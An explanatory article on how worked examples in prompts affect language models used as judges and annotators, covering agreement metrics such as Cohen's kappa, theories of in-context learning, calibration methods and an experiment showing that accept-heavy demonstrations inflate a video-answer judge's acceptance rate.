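# Few-shot demonstrations for language models used as judges and annotators

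## Language models as judges and the worked examples they are shown

A large language model is a program that continues text, using patterns it learned from a very large body of writing. Since about 2023, researchers and companies have used such models as judges, which grade, compare or label output, most often text from another model. People used to do this work. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the practice its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge", and its usual justification. Human grading is slow and expensive, and GPT-4, a leading model at the time, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another.

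A language-model judge still has to be told what a good output looks like. Users ordinarily do this with a written instruction. They can also put worked examples in the prompt, each pairing an item with the verdict it received, and let the model apply the pattern to new items. Such examples can bring the judge's verdicts closer to human ones, but they can also move them further away or only appear to help, and many users would not notice the difference. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, cite a review of text-generation research in which fewer than 8% of the studies with a language-model judge checked it against human judgement.

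### Formats of judging

In the simplest format, the judge accepts or rejects a single output. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, used this format to mark answers to questions about short videos. The judge received the reference answer and a model's answer, and returned Yes or No.

A judge can instead return a score on a scale, and the choice of scale can affect the score. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff had ten models rate the toxicity of sentences on four different scales, changing only the scale moved a judge's average rating by up to 0.93 points, after conversion to a common range of 1 to 7. The same task can often take either form. *Jagged Judges* (2026) poses one safety question both as a choice between "safe" and "unsafe" and as a 1–5 rating with a description of each grade.

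In the third format, the model chooses between two outputs, sometimes with a tie allowed. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), for instance, models picked the better of two AI safety research proposals. As Zheng and colleagues point out, comparison reveals small differences that separate scores may miss. However, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, so comparing ten systems takes 45 pairs.

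### A prompt with and without demonstrations

Here is an invented prompt for an accept-or-reject judge:

```
Decide whether the summary is true to the notice.
Answer ACCEPT or REJECT.

Notice: The pool shuts at 6 pm on Fridays.
Summary: The pool is shut on Fridays.
Verdict:
```

The first two lines are the instruction. The notice and its summary form the item, and the model's continuation after "Verdict:" is the verdict. The prompt contains no worked examples, so it is zero-shot. With two examples it becomes few-shot:

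```
Decide whether the summary is true to the notice.
Answer ACCEPT or REJECT.

Notice: Children under 12 enter the museum free.
Summary: The museum charges nothing for under-12s.
Verdict: ACCEPT

Notice: Bus 14 will skip Mill Street until Monday.
Summary: Bus 14 will not run until Monday.
Verdict: REJECT

Notice: The pool shuts at 6 pm on Fridays.
Summary: The pool is shut on Fridays.
Verdict:
```

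Each of the two completed blocks is a demonstration. Prompts with dozens or hundreds of them go by the name many-shot, and the stock of labelled items from which someone picks them is the demonstration pool. A demonstration can also carry a rationale, a written reason for its verdict:

```
Notice: Children under 12 enter the museum free.
Summary: The museum charges nothing for under-12s.
Verdict: ACCEPT
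Reason: Same fact in other words.

Notice: Bus 14 will skip Mill Street until Monday.
Summary: Bus 14 will not run until Monday.
Verdict: REJECT
Reason: The bus still runs. It only misses one street.
```

The bus example is directly relevant to the pool summary because both summaries describe a partial closure as a complete one, and the rationale states the objection explicitly. But a demonstration reflects the standard of whoever labeled it. A more lenient reader might have marked the bus summary ACCEPT, and the prompt would then have favored accepting the pool summary too.

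Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Generation to Judgment*, a survey of the field, write a judge as a function from candidate outputs to a result. With the rest of the prompt spelled out, the function is

v = J(I, D, x; θ)

where v is the verdict, I the instruction, x the item, and D the list of demonstrations (x₁, v₁), …, (xₖ, vₖ), each with a rationale rᵢ if there is one. Zero-shot judging is the case k = 0. The symbol θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training fixed, and no prompt alters them. Take the demonstrations out of the next call and the zero-shot judge is back. In-context learning is the name for a change in behaviour that arises in this way, from examples in the prompt alone.

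In its last step, the judge in the video study assigns a probability to "Yes" and to "No", and the more probable answer becomes the verdict. Demonstrations can affect the verdict only by shifting those two probabilities. They may do so by conveying a standard, or merely because "Yes" occurs more often among them, an effect known as label bias.

Three other ways of steering a judge are easy to confuse with demonstrations. A rubric is a set of written instructions that state the criteria for judging, so it belongs to I. The model has to apply the criteria itself, whereas a demonstration shows a judgment without stating the criteria behind it. Experimenters often change both at once. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's longest prompts added detailed instructions, a reasoning procedure and a larger set of examples. On a task of marking answers correct or incorrect, wrongful acceptances made up 81.3% of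 the judges' errors with the bare prompt and 52.4% with the longest one, but those figures don't show how much of the drop the examples caused.

A judge model can be given a summary of the annotator ("a retired nurse who dislikes padding") or demonstrations that record what that person decided. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) favour the person's own verdicts, arguing that descriptions often contain too little detail to predict preferences on a particular task.

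Fine-tuning trains the model further on labelled verdicts, which changes θ. The same hundred labelled items could serve as training data or as demonstrations. Training happens once, but demonstrations must be included in every call. Zheng and colleagues found that three demonstrations made each GPT-4 call four times as expensive.

### What counts as the right verdict

Even when an item has a verifiable answer, as a sum does, the reference used to score the judges is worth checking. Vaugrante and Hagendorff report average accuracy of 96.5% for judges that were given the verified solutions and marked answers to 600 hard exam questions. But for 553 of the 600, the "correct" mark was the majority vote of the judges themselves, who agreed at a rate of 90% or more, so the figure partly measures how well the judges agree with each other.

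When there is no known correct answer, the usual reference is a consensus label, which combines several annotators' verdicts, mostly by majority vote. In *BARC-Bench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents take harmful actions, the judge agreed with the majority of three human reviewers on 90.0% of 300 attempts, while pairs of reviewers agreed with each other 93.3% of the time on average. The reviewers could see the judge's verdicts, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

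A consensus also depends on who takes part. All three judges in *Whose Gold?* (2026) agreed more with the majority of crowd workers than with the majority of experts, by roughly five to seven percentage points. *AltRA-Test* (2026) proposes a test of whether a judge can stand in for annotators. In a simulation with two camps of annotators, judges that followed the larger camp passed at high rates, while those that followed the smaller camp rarely passed when the larger one dominated the pool.

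The remaining possibility is to measure the judge against one person's own verdicts. That person is the target annotator. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each mark six summaries, and a judge marks them too:

| Summary | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Majority | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | accept | accept | reject | accept | accept |
| 2 | accept | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| 3 | reject | reject | accept | reject | reject |
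| 4 | reject | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| 5 | accept | accept | reject | accept | accept |
| 6 | reject | accept | reject | reject | reject |

The judge matches the majority label on all six items. It matches Ana's label on six, Ben's on five, and Cleo's on only three, which is no better than a coin flip. If Cleo is the target annotator, the judge is useless, and its score against the majority label would not show this.

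Real annotators disagree with the majority often enough for this to matter. He and colleagues collected three opinions on each of 1,400 pairs of chatbot replies, and an annotator's verdict differed from the consensus on 20.2% of items for harmlessness and 23.3% for helpfulness. A perfect predictor of the majority would get all of those verdicts wrong. These disagreements are not necessarily due to carelessness. In a small study in *JudgeProfile* (2026), seven people compared pairs of answers and agreed on the winner 62.1% of the time but on the answers' attributes 92.3% of the time, so they mostly saw the same qualities and weighed them differently.

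### Accuracy, consistency and Cohen's kappa

Accuracy is the share of items on which the judge's verdict matches the reference. It is also called raw agreement when the reference is human. Run-to-run consistency is the share of items on which the judge gives the same verdict when it gets the same prompt again. Consistency is easy to report because it needs no human labels, but it is also easy to read too much into, because a judge that answered ACCEPT to every item would be perfectly consistent.

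Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small models score 300 answers three times each on a scale of 0 to 100. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%. But their scores correlated with the average of nine human raters at only 0.275 and 0.340, where 1 would be a perfect match, while the humans correlated with each other at 0.967. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared 21 judges and also found that consistent judgments can be poor ones. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 for agreement with itself across runs, yet the share of wins it gave to the first-listed answer was 19 points away from an even split.

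Another kind of consistency is whether a judge gives the same verdict when the order of two answers is swapped, and demonstrations can improve it. Zheng and colleagues found that three demonstrations raised the share of GPT-4's verdicts that stayed the same after the swap from 65.0% to 77.5%. They warned that "high consistency may not imply high accuracy". GPT-4 had also written the verdicts in those demonstrations, so the gain doesn't show whether its judgments moved closer to human standards.

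Accuracy has a weakness of its own, because a judge can earn a good deal of it by leaning towards the commoner verdict. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p is the observed agreement between two raters and e is the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each rater uses each verdict, then

κ = (p − e) / (1 − e)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would produce, and negative values are worse than chance.

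Suppose a human accepts 90 of 100 summaries and a lenient judge accepts 98. They both accept 89 and both reject one, while the judge accepts nine that the human rejected and rejects one that the human accepted. Raw agreement is therefore p = 90/100 = 0.90. By chance, both would accept with probability 0.90 × 0.98 = 0.882 and both would reject with probability 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.002, so chance agreement is e = 0.884. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.884) / (1 − 0.884) = 0.016 / 0.116, or about 0.14. A judge that accepted all 100 summaries would also have 90% raw agreement, but its kappa would be exactly 0. Cleo's kappa with the judge in the table is also 0, because observed and chance agreement are both one half.

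In one condition of the video study, Ahmad and colleagues counted 66 false acceptances and 7 false rejections among 200 answers. The judge accepted 86% of the answers, compared with 56.5% accepted by human consensus. Raw agreement was 63.5% and chance agreement was 54.7%, giving a kappa of 0.195. The two human annotators agreed with each other on 85% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.693.

Kappa also needs to be interpreted with care. Norman and colleagues equate 85% raw agreement on MT-Bench, the question set that Zheng and colleagues built, with a kappa of about 0.48. Chance correction alone does not explain that gap. If three verdicts (first, second, tie) were equally common, chance agreement would be a third, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. The raw figure excludes items that humans called ties and the kappa apparently includes them, so the two numbers seem to describe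 different sets of items. Kappa also becomes erratic when nearly all verdicts are the same. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), ratings of the form of legal summaries agreed exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point, yet the weighted kappa was −0.11.

Any of these scores needs a human score for comparison, and the choice of human comparison can reverse the result. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a study in which nine students rated the readability of 124 pieces of code. On Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that handles many raters and ordered scales, the students agreed with one another at 0.23, and a model, Mistral Large, agreed with their median at 0.28. But a median smooths out individual quirks, so it is easier to agree with than another student. Measuring each student against the median of the other eight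 gave 0.40, which is higher than the model's score, although the difference was not statistically significant.

### Leakage

Leakage occurs when information about a test item's correct verdict reaches the judge through its demonstrations or the way they were selected. It raises measured accuracy without making the judge better on unlabelled items.

*PrivacyAlign* (2026) openly includes an extreme condition in which the judge sees annotators' labels for the same response it has to judge. The standard precaution is to keep the demonstration items separate from the test items. In the PersonaJudge experiments, He and colleagues reserved 40 of each annotator's judgements as the demonstration pool and tested the model only on the other 60.

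## Theory: how examples change a model's verdict

The formula v = J(I, D, x; θ) includes demonstrations as an input to the judge's verdict but does not explain how they affect it. Researchers have proposed four main explanations, and the bus demonstration from the earlier prompt shows how they differ. In that demonstration, the summary said a bus was cancelled when it was only skipping one street, and the verdict was REJECT. The judge must now evaluate a summary that says a pool is closed when it is only closing early.

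On the *recognition* account, the model could already check a summary against a notice, and the demonstration only helped it identify the task and the permitted answers. On the *mapping* account, the model learned a rule from the pairing of item and verdict, such as "reject a summary that overstates a closure". On the *prior* account, one more REJECT in the prompt makes REJECT more likely for every item, regardless of the bus item's content. On the *copying* account, the model repeats the bus verdict because the pool summary resembles the bus summary.

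A model could do all four with a single prompt, but the difference matters to someone who wants a judge to predict Cleo, the annotator who often disagreed with the majority. The judge would learn her standard through mapping, and copying would reproduce it for items like those she has already marked. Recognition and a shifted prior would not teach the judge her standard at all.

### The Bayesian account

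Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, treat in-context learning as inference about what kind of text the prompt is. A model that has to predict the next word of a biography does better once it has worked out that the text is a biography. Xie and colleagues call such a hidden property of a document a concept. With c for a concept, and leaving out the instruction for simplicity, the account has three steps:

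1. Training gives the model a prior p(c), which reflects how common each concept was in the training text.
2. The demonstrations update it by Bayes' rule: p(c | D, x) ∝ p(D, x | c) p(c).
3. The model averages its prediction over the concepts: p(v | D, x) = Σ p(v | D, x, c) p(c | D, x), summing over c.

Suppose there are only two concepts. Lenient checking has a prior of 0.8 and accepts an overstated closure with probability 0.9. Strict checking has a prior of 0.2 and accepts one with probability 0.1. Without demonstrations, the pool summary gets ACCEPT with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The demonstration's REJECT on the bus summary is nine times as likely under strict checking, so the weights become 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for lenient and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for strict, which normalize to 31% and 69%. The probability of ACCEPT drops to 0.35. A second demonstration of the same kind lowers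 it to 0.14.

Each such demonstration divides the odds of the lenient concept by nine. Xie and colleagues prove a general version. The weight of any other concept relative to the correct one is exp(n·r), where n is the number of demonstrations and r is the average log-likelihood ratio per demonstration (here −ln 9, or about −2.2). If r converges to a negative value, the wrong concept's weight approaches zero as n grows. This requires the concepts to differ by more than the error introduced by formatting the prompt as a string of unrelated examples, which is unlike ordinary text. When the concepts are too close to separate, prediction error still falls as the examples get longer, so both the items and the verdicts carry information.

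The proof assumes that the training documents come from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes where an unseen state produces each word. It also assumes that the correct concept was among those in training, which is the more important assumption for a judge. If training included something like Cleo's standard, the model could select it from a few of her verdicts. If not, the theorem gives no reason to expect the model to learn it from those verdicts. So the Bayesian account mostly formalizes recognition, although selecting from a large enough stock of concepts is hard to tell apart from learning a new rule.

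### Induction heads and copying

Bayes' rule describes which probabilities come out of the model, and leaves open what happens inside it. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, propose a mechanism. Most language models are transformers, and a transformer contains many attention heads, components that move information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. An induction head completes repeated patterns: after [A][B] … [A], it raises the probability of [B]. It depends on a second head in an earlier layer. If "Verdict:" counts as a single token (the unit of text a model reads), the steps in a judge's prompt are these:

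1. The head in the earlier layer copies into each token some information about the token before it. ACCEPT in the museum demonstration and REJECT in the bus demonstration now both carry a trace of "Verdict:".
2. At the end of the prompt the current token is again "Verdict:". The induction head searches for tokens that carry this trace, and attends to ACCEPT and REJECT.
3. The head raises the probability of the tokens it attends to.

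This literal version could explain why a judge answers in the vocabulary of its demonstrations, and perhaps why the more common verdict becomes more likely. But it cannot distinguish the museum item from the bus item. Olsson and colleagues suggest a fuzzy version that could, [A\*][B\*] … [A] → [B], where A\* only has to resemble A. If the pool item matches the bus item better than the museum item, REJECT receives more attention than ACCEPT.

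The mechanism can work in a very small network. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) trained a network with just two attention layers, one head in each, to predict an item's label from earlier pairs of items and labels. The mechanism's importance in large models is less certain, because Olsson and colleagues had causal evidence for small models but mainly correlational evidence for large ones. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later disabled the induction heads in three models that were learning artificial token sequences. The performance of the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable weights) fell to chance. The model with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance, and disabling the same number of other heads made little difference.

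Carrying a verdict over from an example about a bus to a case about a pool takes more than matching tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found induction heads that copy whole words by meaning, separate from those that copy individual tokens. When they disabled the token-level heads, models paraphrased text instead of copying it exactly. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that removing one group of heads destroyed the model's ability to recognise which labels the task uses, while removing another mainly lowered its accuracy in choosing among them. Recognising the labels and mapping inputs to them therefore seem to coexist in the same model.

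*In-Context Learning* (Parry, Ganguly and Chandra, 2024) compares learning from demonstrations to k-nearest-neighbour classification, which gives a new item the most common label among the k labelled items most similar to it. Nearest-neighbour voting needs no language model to produce the verdict, so researchers can run it on the same demonstrations to see how much the model adds.

### The early classification experiments

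The prior account comes from *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021), which studied GPT-3. Given four labelled film reviews, a small version of GPT-3 classified new reviews with 54.3% to 93.4% accuracy, depending only on the order of those four examples. The paper traced much of this instability to majority-label bias, a tendency to give the most frequent answer in the prompt, and recency bias, a tendency to repeat answers near the end of the prompt. Recency bias could outweigh majority-label bias. After three positive reviews followed by one negative, the model called nearly 90% of new reviews negative.

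The damage was typically a simple shift in the model's probabilities. With one prompt, the model separated good reviews from bad ones well but gave nearly all of them too high a probability of "Positive". Raising the cut-off for "Positive" from 0.5 to 0.68 would have made it 94% accurate.

The recognition account draws mainly on Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022). *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* tested six models, each with two ways of computing the answer, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. The prompts held 16 demonstrations, and in one condition random labels replaced all the correct ones. Performance fell by only 0 to 5 points, averaging 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Other changes often lowered performance more. Replacing the example inputs with sentences from an unrelated source lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups, and using random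 English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. Using more than eight demonstrations improved performance little. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations mainly convey the set of labels, the kind of input and the format, and that the model can already do the task.

This result is weaker evidence about judges than it first appears. The averages hide large differences, including a loss of nearly 14 points for one model on a dataset of financial news. Random labels also don't give the model a different rule to follow, so the experiment can't show whether it would follow one. And most language models can already recognize a positive film review, whereas Cleo's standard for summaries is not widely known.

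### Models that do follow altered labels

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) tested a contrary rule by reversing the labels in the demonstrations, so that positive reviews were labelled "negative" and vice versa. They used 16 demonstrations per class and scored the answers against the true labels, so a model following the reversed rule should score well below 50%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Small models' scores barely changed, and those of the original GPT-3 models fell only to chance. Large models can therefore learn a mapping from demonstrations even when it contradicts what the labels normally mean.

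Instruction tuning, which trains a model further on tasks phrased as instructions, made this harder. With fully reversed labels, the accuracy of Google's PaLM fell to 31%, while that of its instruction-tuned versions never fell below chance. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) partly restored the ability by training models on examples whose labels were arbitrary symbols. The effect of instruction tuning matters here because people normally use instruction-tuned models as judges.

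Later work has made model size look less decisive. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave eight models of 1 to 12 billion parameters up to eight examples with reversed labels. On film reviews, the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B scored 92.5% with eight correct examples and 47.4% with eight reversed ones, so after the reversed examples it consistently followed neither the true labels nor the reversed ones. Krishna Kumar argues that small models cannot override the meaning of a label. The main statistic offered for this is an override rate of exactly zero, but that rate is zero by definition, because it counts answers that match both the true label and its opposite, which no answer can do. The losses also grew with the number of reversed examples, from 5–10 points with one to more than 40 with eight, which looks more like partial learning of the reversed labels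 than an inability to learn them. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that all the models it tested, including some with 1.2 to 1.4 billion parameters, learned reversed labels on some tasks.

The Bayesian account can explain this, because a strong prior takes more evidence to overturn. If the lenient concept in the earlier example had started with odds of 999 to 1 over strict checking, three rejections would have left it slightly ahead, and a fourth would have put it behind. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) tested such a belief-updating formula on reversed labels for financial news. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.96 with the model's behaviour on held-out conditions, and reversing the labels took substantially more examples than getting the model to adopt a persona.

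The closest experiment to judging is by Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*. They had models sort political texts into categories using a codebook of written definitions, which served as a rubric, and demonstrations chosen for their similarity to each new text. They then changed the labels on the demonstrations but not the texts. The written definitions did little to counteract demonstrations that contradicted them. On reports of political violence in Pakistan, Llama-3.3-70B's weighted F1 against the original labels fell from 0.806 to 0.430, although the original definitions were still in the prompt. (Weighted F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false assignments.) When the definitions changed but the demonstrations did not, the model scored 0.392 against the new definitions. Changing both raised this to 0.793.

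Mishra and colleagues also ran nearest-neighbour voting on the same demonstrations. On the two tasks where demonstrations helped most, voting alone recovered 74% to 93% of the improvement they gave the smaller model, Mistral-7B. The language models' advantage over voting was largest when the neighbours' labels were split, while voting did as well or better when the labels were unanimous. A gain from similar demonstrations is therefore poor evidence that the model has learned the annotator's general standard, though these results don't prove that the model copies from its neighbours internally.

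*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) makes a more direct case for copying. Six models with up to 8 billion parameters and no instruction tuning had to choose between "dog" and "cat". When all eight demonstrations were labelled "cat", accuracy on descriptions of dogs was at most 12%, against 51–86% with balanced labels. When the labels were a mixture of five nonsense words, the four models tested put 42–67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu concludes that models treat the labels they have seen as a complete list of possible answers, and that this contradicts the Bayesian account, since varied nonsense is not evidence for any coherent concept.

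That conclusion is too strong, because "Answer with one of the labels shown" is a plausible concept that could easily have appeared in a model's training data. Liu also found that one model's middle layers represented the right answer before later layers overrode it, and argues that no Bayesian calculation would work out an answer and then discard it. But the Bayesian account concerns only the final probabilities, not the order in which the layers compute them. The experiments do show that the labels in the examples can outweigh the information a small model has about the item.

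### The label prior as a formula

For a Yes/No judge, the prior account fits in one line:

P(Yes) = sigmoid(z + b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(z + b))

Here z is the log-odds of Yes that the item would get with neutral demonstrations, and b is a shift that the demonstrations add to every item. If z = −0.5 and b = 0, the probability of Yes is 0.38 and the verdict is No. If three in four demonstrations are labeled Yes and b is the log-odds of that share, ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3 ≈ 1.10, the probability rises to sigmoid(0.60) = 0.65 and the verdict changes to Yes. If only one in four is labeled Yes, b = −ln 3 and the probability is sigmoid(−1.60) = 0.17.

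Setting b to the log-odds of the label frequencies is a convenient assumption for illustration. It gives the right direction for majority-label bias, but real models need not follow it. When GPT-3 was shown three positive reviews followed by a negative one, recency bias shifted its predictions toward negative.

The formula also predicts which verdicts will change. With b = ln 3, No becomes Yes only for items with z between −1.10 and 0, which means a neutral probability of Yes between 0.25 and 0.5. The opposite skew changes verdicts only for items with a neutral probability between 0.5 and 0.75. Equal and opposite shifts can therefore change very different numbers of verdicts if one band contains more items than the other. Ahmad and colleagues found a one-sided effect of this kind in their video judge, and attribute it to a label prior acting on a judge that already leaned towards Yes. They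 did not record the judge's log-odds, so it's unclear whether the items were distributed as they would have to be for the formula to explain the effect.

### Calibration and its limits

If the demonstrations add the same b to every item, then measuring b is enough to remove it. Contextual calibration, which Zhao and colleagues proposed, does this with an input that has no content, such as "N/A". An unbiased model should find each label equally likely for such an input. Let p_cf(y) be the probability that the model actually gives to label y for it. The corrected score for a real item is

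q(y) = p(y) / p_cf(y)

and the label with the highest score becomes the verdict. In Zhao and colleagues' example, "N/A" came out as 61.8% positive and 38.2% negative. Suppose a real review gets 55% positive and 45% negative. The corrected scores are 0.55/0.618 = 0.89 and 0.45/0.382 = 1.18, so the verdict changes to negative. Rescaled to sum to 1, they are 0.43 and 0.57.

Zhao and colleagues calibrated the model using an average over three content-free inputs, which raised accuracy by up to 30 points. With four demonstrations, calibration raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy at sorting news by topic from 61.0% to 85.9%. It made little difference on film reviews, where accuracy was already above 93%.

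The weak point is that the content-free input can introduce its own bias. *Batch Calibration* (2023) points out that in tasks that compare two texts, "N/A" next to "N/A" looks like a match, so the model leans towards "entailment" for reasons unrelated to the demonstrations. *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, lists the same limitation. It especially affects judges, because they usually compare an output with a source or a reference. For example, a judge could reasonably rate "N/A" as an accurate summary of a notice that reads "N/A".

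Batch calibration estimates the bias from real items instead. It averages the model's probabilities for each label over a batch of M unlabelled test items and divides by that average:

p̄(y) = (1/M) Σ p(y | D, xᵢ),  q(y) = p(y) / p̄(y)

Suppose four summaries have Yes probabilities of 0.90, 0.80, 0.65 and 0.45. The averages are 0.70 for Yes and 0.30 for No. Dividing each probability by its label's average gives the third summary 0.65/0.70 = 0.93 for Yes and 0.35/0.30 = 1.17 for No, so its verdict changes from Yes to No. The other three verdicts stay the same. With two labels, a summary gets a Yes when its Yes probability is above the batch average.

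Batch calibration can cause serious errors when the model is a judge. If four excellent summaries score 0.96, 0.92, 0.88 and 0.84, the average is 0.90, and the last two are rejected because they fall below it. The method cannot distinguish a lenient prompt from a good batch, and it makes each item's verdict depend on the other items in the batch.

Neither method can correct errors that affect only particular items, because each applies the same correction to every item for a given prompt. In a Yes/No task, this means neither can change which of two items the judge rates higher. If the judge rejects the pool summary because the judge copied the verdict from the bus example, or learned the standard of an unusually strict annotator, the error remains after the correction. Liu found that contextual calibration repaired an arithmetic task, where label bias was the only problem, but left a gap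 of 40 points on the dog-and-cat task.

### What each account predicts for a judge

The accounts make different predictions about what happens when an experimenter changes the demonstrations and keeps the test items fixed:

| Change to the demonstrations | Recognition | Mapping | Prior | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the verdicts among the same items | Little change | Agreement with the annotator falls | No change | Verdicts change on items close to a relabelled one |
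| Reverse every verdict in a balanced set | Little change | Verdicts tend to reverse | No change | Verdicts reverse on items close to a demonstration |
| Include more accepted items, judged by the same standard | Little change | Little change | More acceptances everywhere | More acceptances close to the added items |
| Replace Ana's verdicts with Cleo's | Little change | Verdicts move towards Cleo's on all kinds of items | Only her acceptance rate matters | Verdicts move towards Cleo's close to items she marked |

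Shuffling is the most informative of these changes because it preserves the items, the format and the label balance. It does change the order of the verdicts, so it takes several shuffles to average out recency. If a judge does equally well with shuffled verdicts, its gain over zero-shot came from recognition or from the prior. If it does worse, mapping or copying was at work. Test items that resemble none of the demonstrations can separate the two, because only mapping should still help on them. If the judge is copying, the gains should be largest when a test item has a near-duplicate among the demonstrations, which is where leakage is most likely. Even then, the copying may be incomplete. *Humans Hallucinate Too* (2025) put test items into the prompt with their labels attached, asked models to repeat the labels, and counted a failure to repeat a random label as desirable behaviour.

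The effect of changing the annotator is harder to interpret, because annotators also differ in how many summaries they accept. Ana accepted three of the six summaries in the earlier table and Cleo accepted two. Under the illustrative assumption, b is 0 with Ana's verdicts and ln(2/4) = −0.69 with Cleo's, so Cleo's demonstrations would make the judge stricter even if it learned nothing about her standard. That strictness alone could raise its agreement with her. A judge that rejected all six summaries would match Cleo on four of them, one more than the judge in the table does.

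## Controlled experiments on the mix of labels in the examples

On the prior account, a judge whose demonstrations are mostly acceptances should accept more of everything it judges. To test this, an experiment must change the demonstrations and keep the judged outputs the same. Ahmad and colleagues ran such an experiment with their Yes/No judge of answers about short videos.

### The fixed-answer design

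The pipeline has three stages, none of which involves training. First, a program samples four or eight evenly spaced frames from a video. Then LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B, a model that accepts images as well as text, answers a question about the frames. Finally, the judge, a small text-only model (LLaMA-3.1-8B), compares that answer with the reference answer without access to the video. The judge's instructions describe three cases. A direct match and an indirect match both count as Yes, and a different context counts as No.

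The questions come from two benchmarks. NExT-QA has videos averaging 44 seconds and reference answers that are often phrases. MSVD-QA has clips of under ten seconds and mostly one-word answers.

Each demonstration contains a question, its reference answer, a generated answer and a verdict. Ahmad and colleagues drew five non-overlapping sets of four demonstrations from NExT-QA's training data and used the same sets for both benchmarks. One set is reject-heavy, with one Yes and three Nos, one is accept-heavy, with three Yeses and one No, and two are balanced. The fifth dates from a pilot, before the team controlled the balance, so they left it out of this comparison.

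For each benchmark, the judge evaluated the same 200 generated answers with every set of demonstrations, so any change in a verdict must have come from the demonstrations.

Two graduate-level annotators, who did not see the judge's verdicts, marked the same answers. They disagreed on 30 answers for NExT-QA and 28 for MSVD-QA. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, settled those cases in favor of the more lenient annotator. Ahmad and colleagues point out that a lenient reference makes it harder to show that the judge accepts too many answers. But it also makes a judge that merely matches the reference look better than it is, since the judge may be a little lenient too.

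### Results on the 200 answers

| Benchmark | Demonstrations (Yes:No) | Judge accepts | Humans accept | False accepts | False rejects | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 1:3 | 58.0% | 56.5% | 33 | 30 | 0.357 |
| NExT-QA | 2:2, first set | 55.5% | 56.5% | 40 | 42 | 0.168 |
| NExT-QA | 2:2, second set | 55.0% | 56.5% | 33 | 36 | 0.301 |
| NExT-QA | 3:1 | 86.0% | 56.5% | 66 | 7 | 0.195 |
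| MSVD-QA | 1:3 | 64.0% | 63.5% | 31 | 30 | 0.340 |
| MSVD-QA | 2:2, first set | 61.5% | 63.5% | 35 | 39 | 0.211 |
| MSVD-QA | 2:2, second set | 66.0% | 63.5% | 32 | 27 | 0.354 |
| MSVD-QA | 3:1 | 83.0% | 63.5% | 52 | 13 | 0.209 |

The kappas follow from the error counts. The earlier example of a kappa of 0.195 comes from the accept-heavy set on NExT-QA, which had 66 false accepts and 7 false rejects.

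With the balanced and reject-heavy sets, the judge's acceptance rate stayed within 2.5 points of the human rate. With the accept-heavy set, it rose 29.5 points above the human rate on NExT-QA and 19.5 points above it on MSVD-QA. Of the 87 NExT-QA answers that humans rejected, the judge rejected only 21 with the accept-heavy set, compared with 54 with the reject-heavy set.

Ahmad and colleagues also found a correlation between the share of Yes labels and the acceptance rate of 0.76 on NExT-QA and 0.79 on MSVD-QA. Without the accept-heavy set, the correlations become −0.99 and −0.06. They therefore describe a jump in a single condition rather than a steady rise in acceptance with the share of Yes labels.

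Kappa did not consistently favor the balanced sets over the accept-heavy one. Ahmad and colleagues cite the accept-heavy set's low kappa as a sign that its extra acceptances were inflation, and agreement did not improve with that set. But one of the balanced sets had a slightly lower kappa on NExT-QA, at 0.168, and nearly the same kappa on MSVD-QA. Its false accepts and false rejects nearly cancelled out, so the overall acceptance rate looked right even though 41% of the individual verdicts were wrong. The other balanced set, with the same label mix, reached 0.301. Label balance therefore matters to anyone who reports the acceptance rate as a benchmark score, but it is not enough to make individual verdicts reliable.

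### Why the shift went only one way

Ahmad and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to a combination of two biases. The demonstrations shift the judge towards their majority label, as in the label-prior formula, and the judge already favours Yes. An accept-heavy set adds to the judge's existing bias and turns many borderline rejections into acceptances, while a reject-heavy set mostly fails to overcome it.

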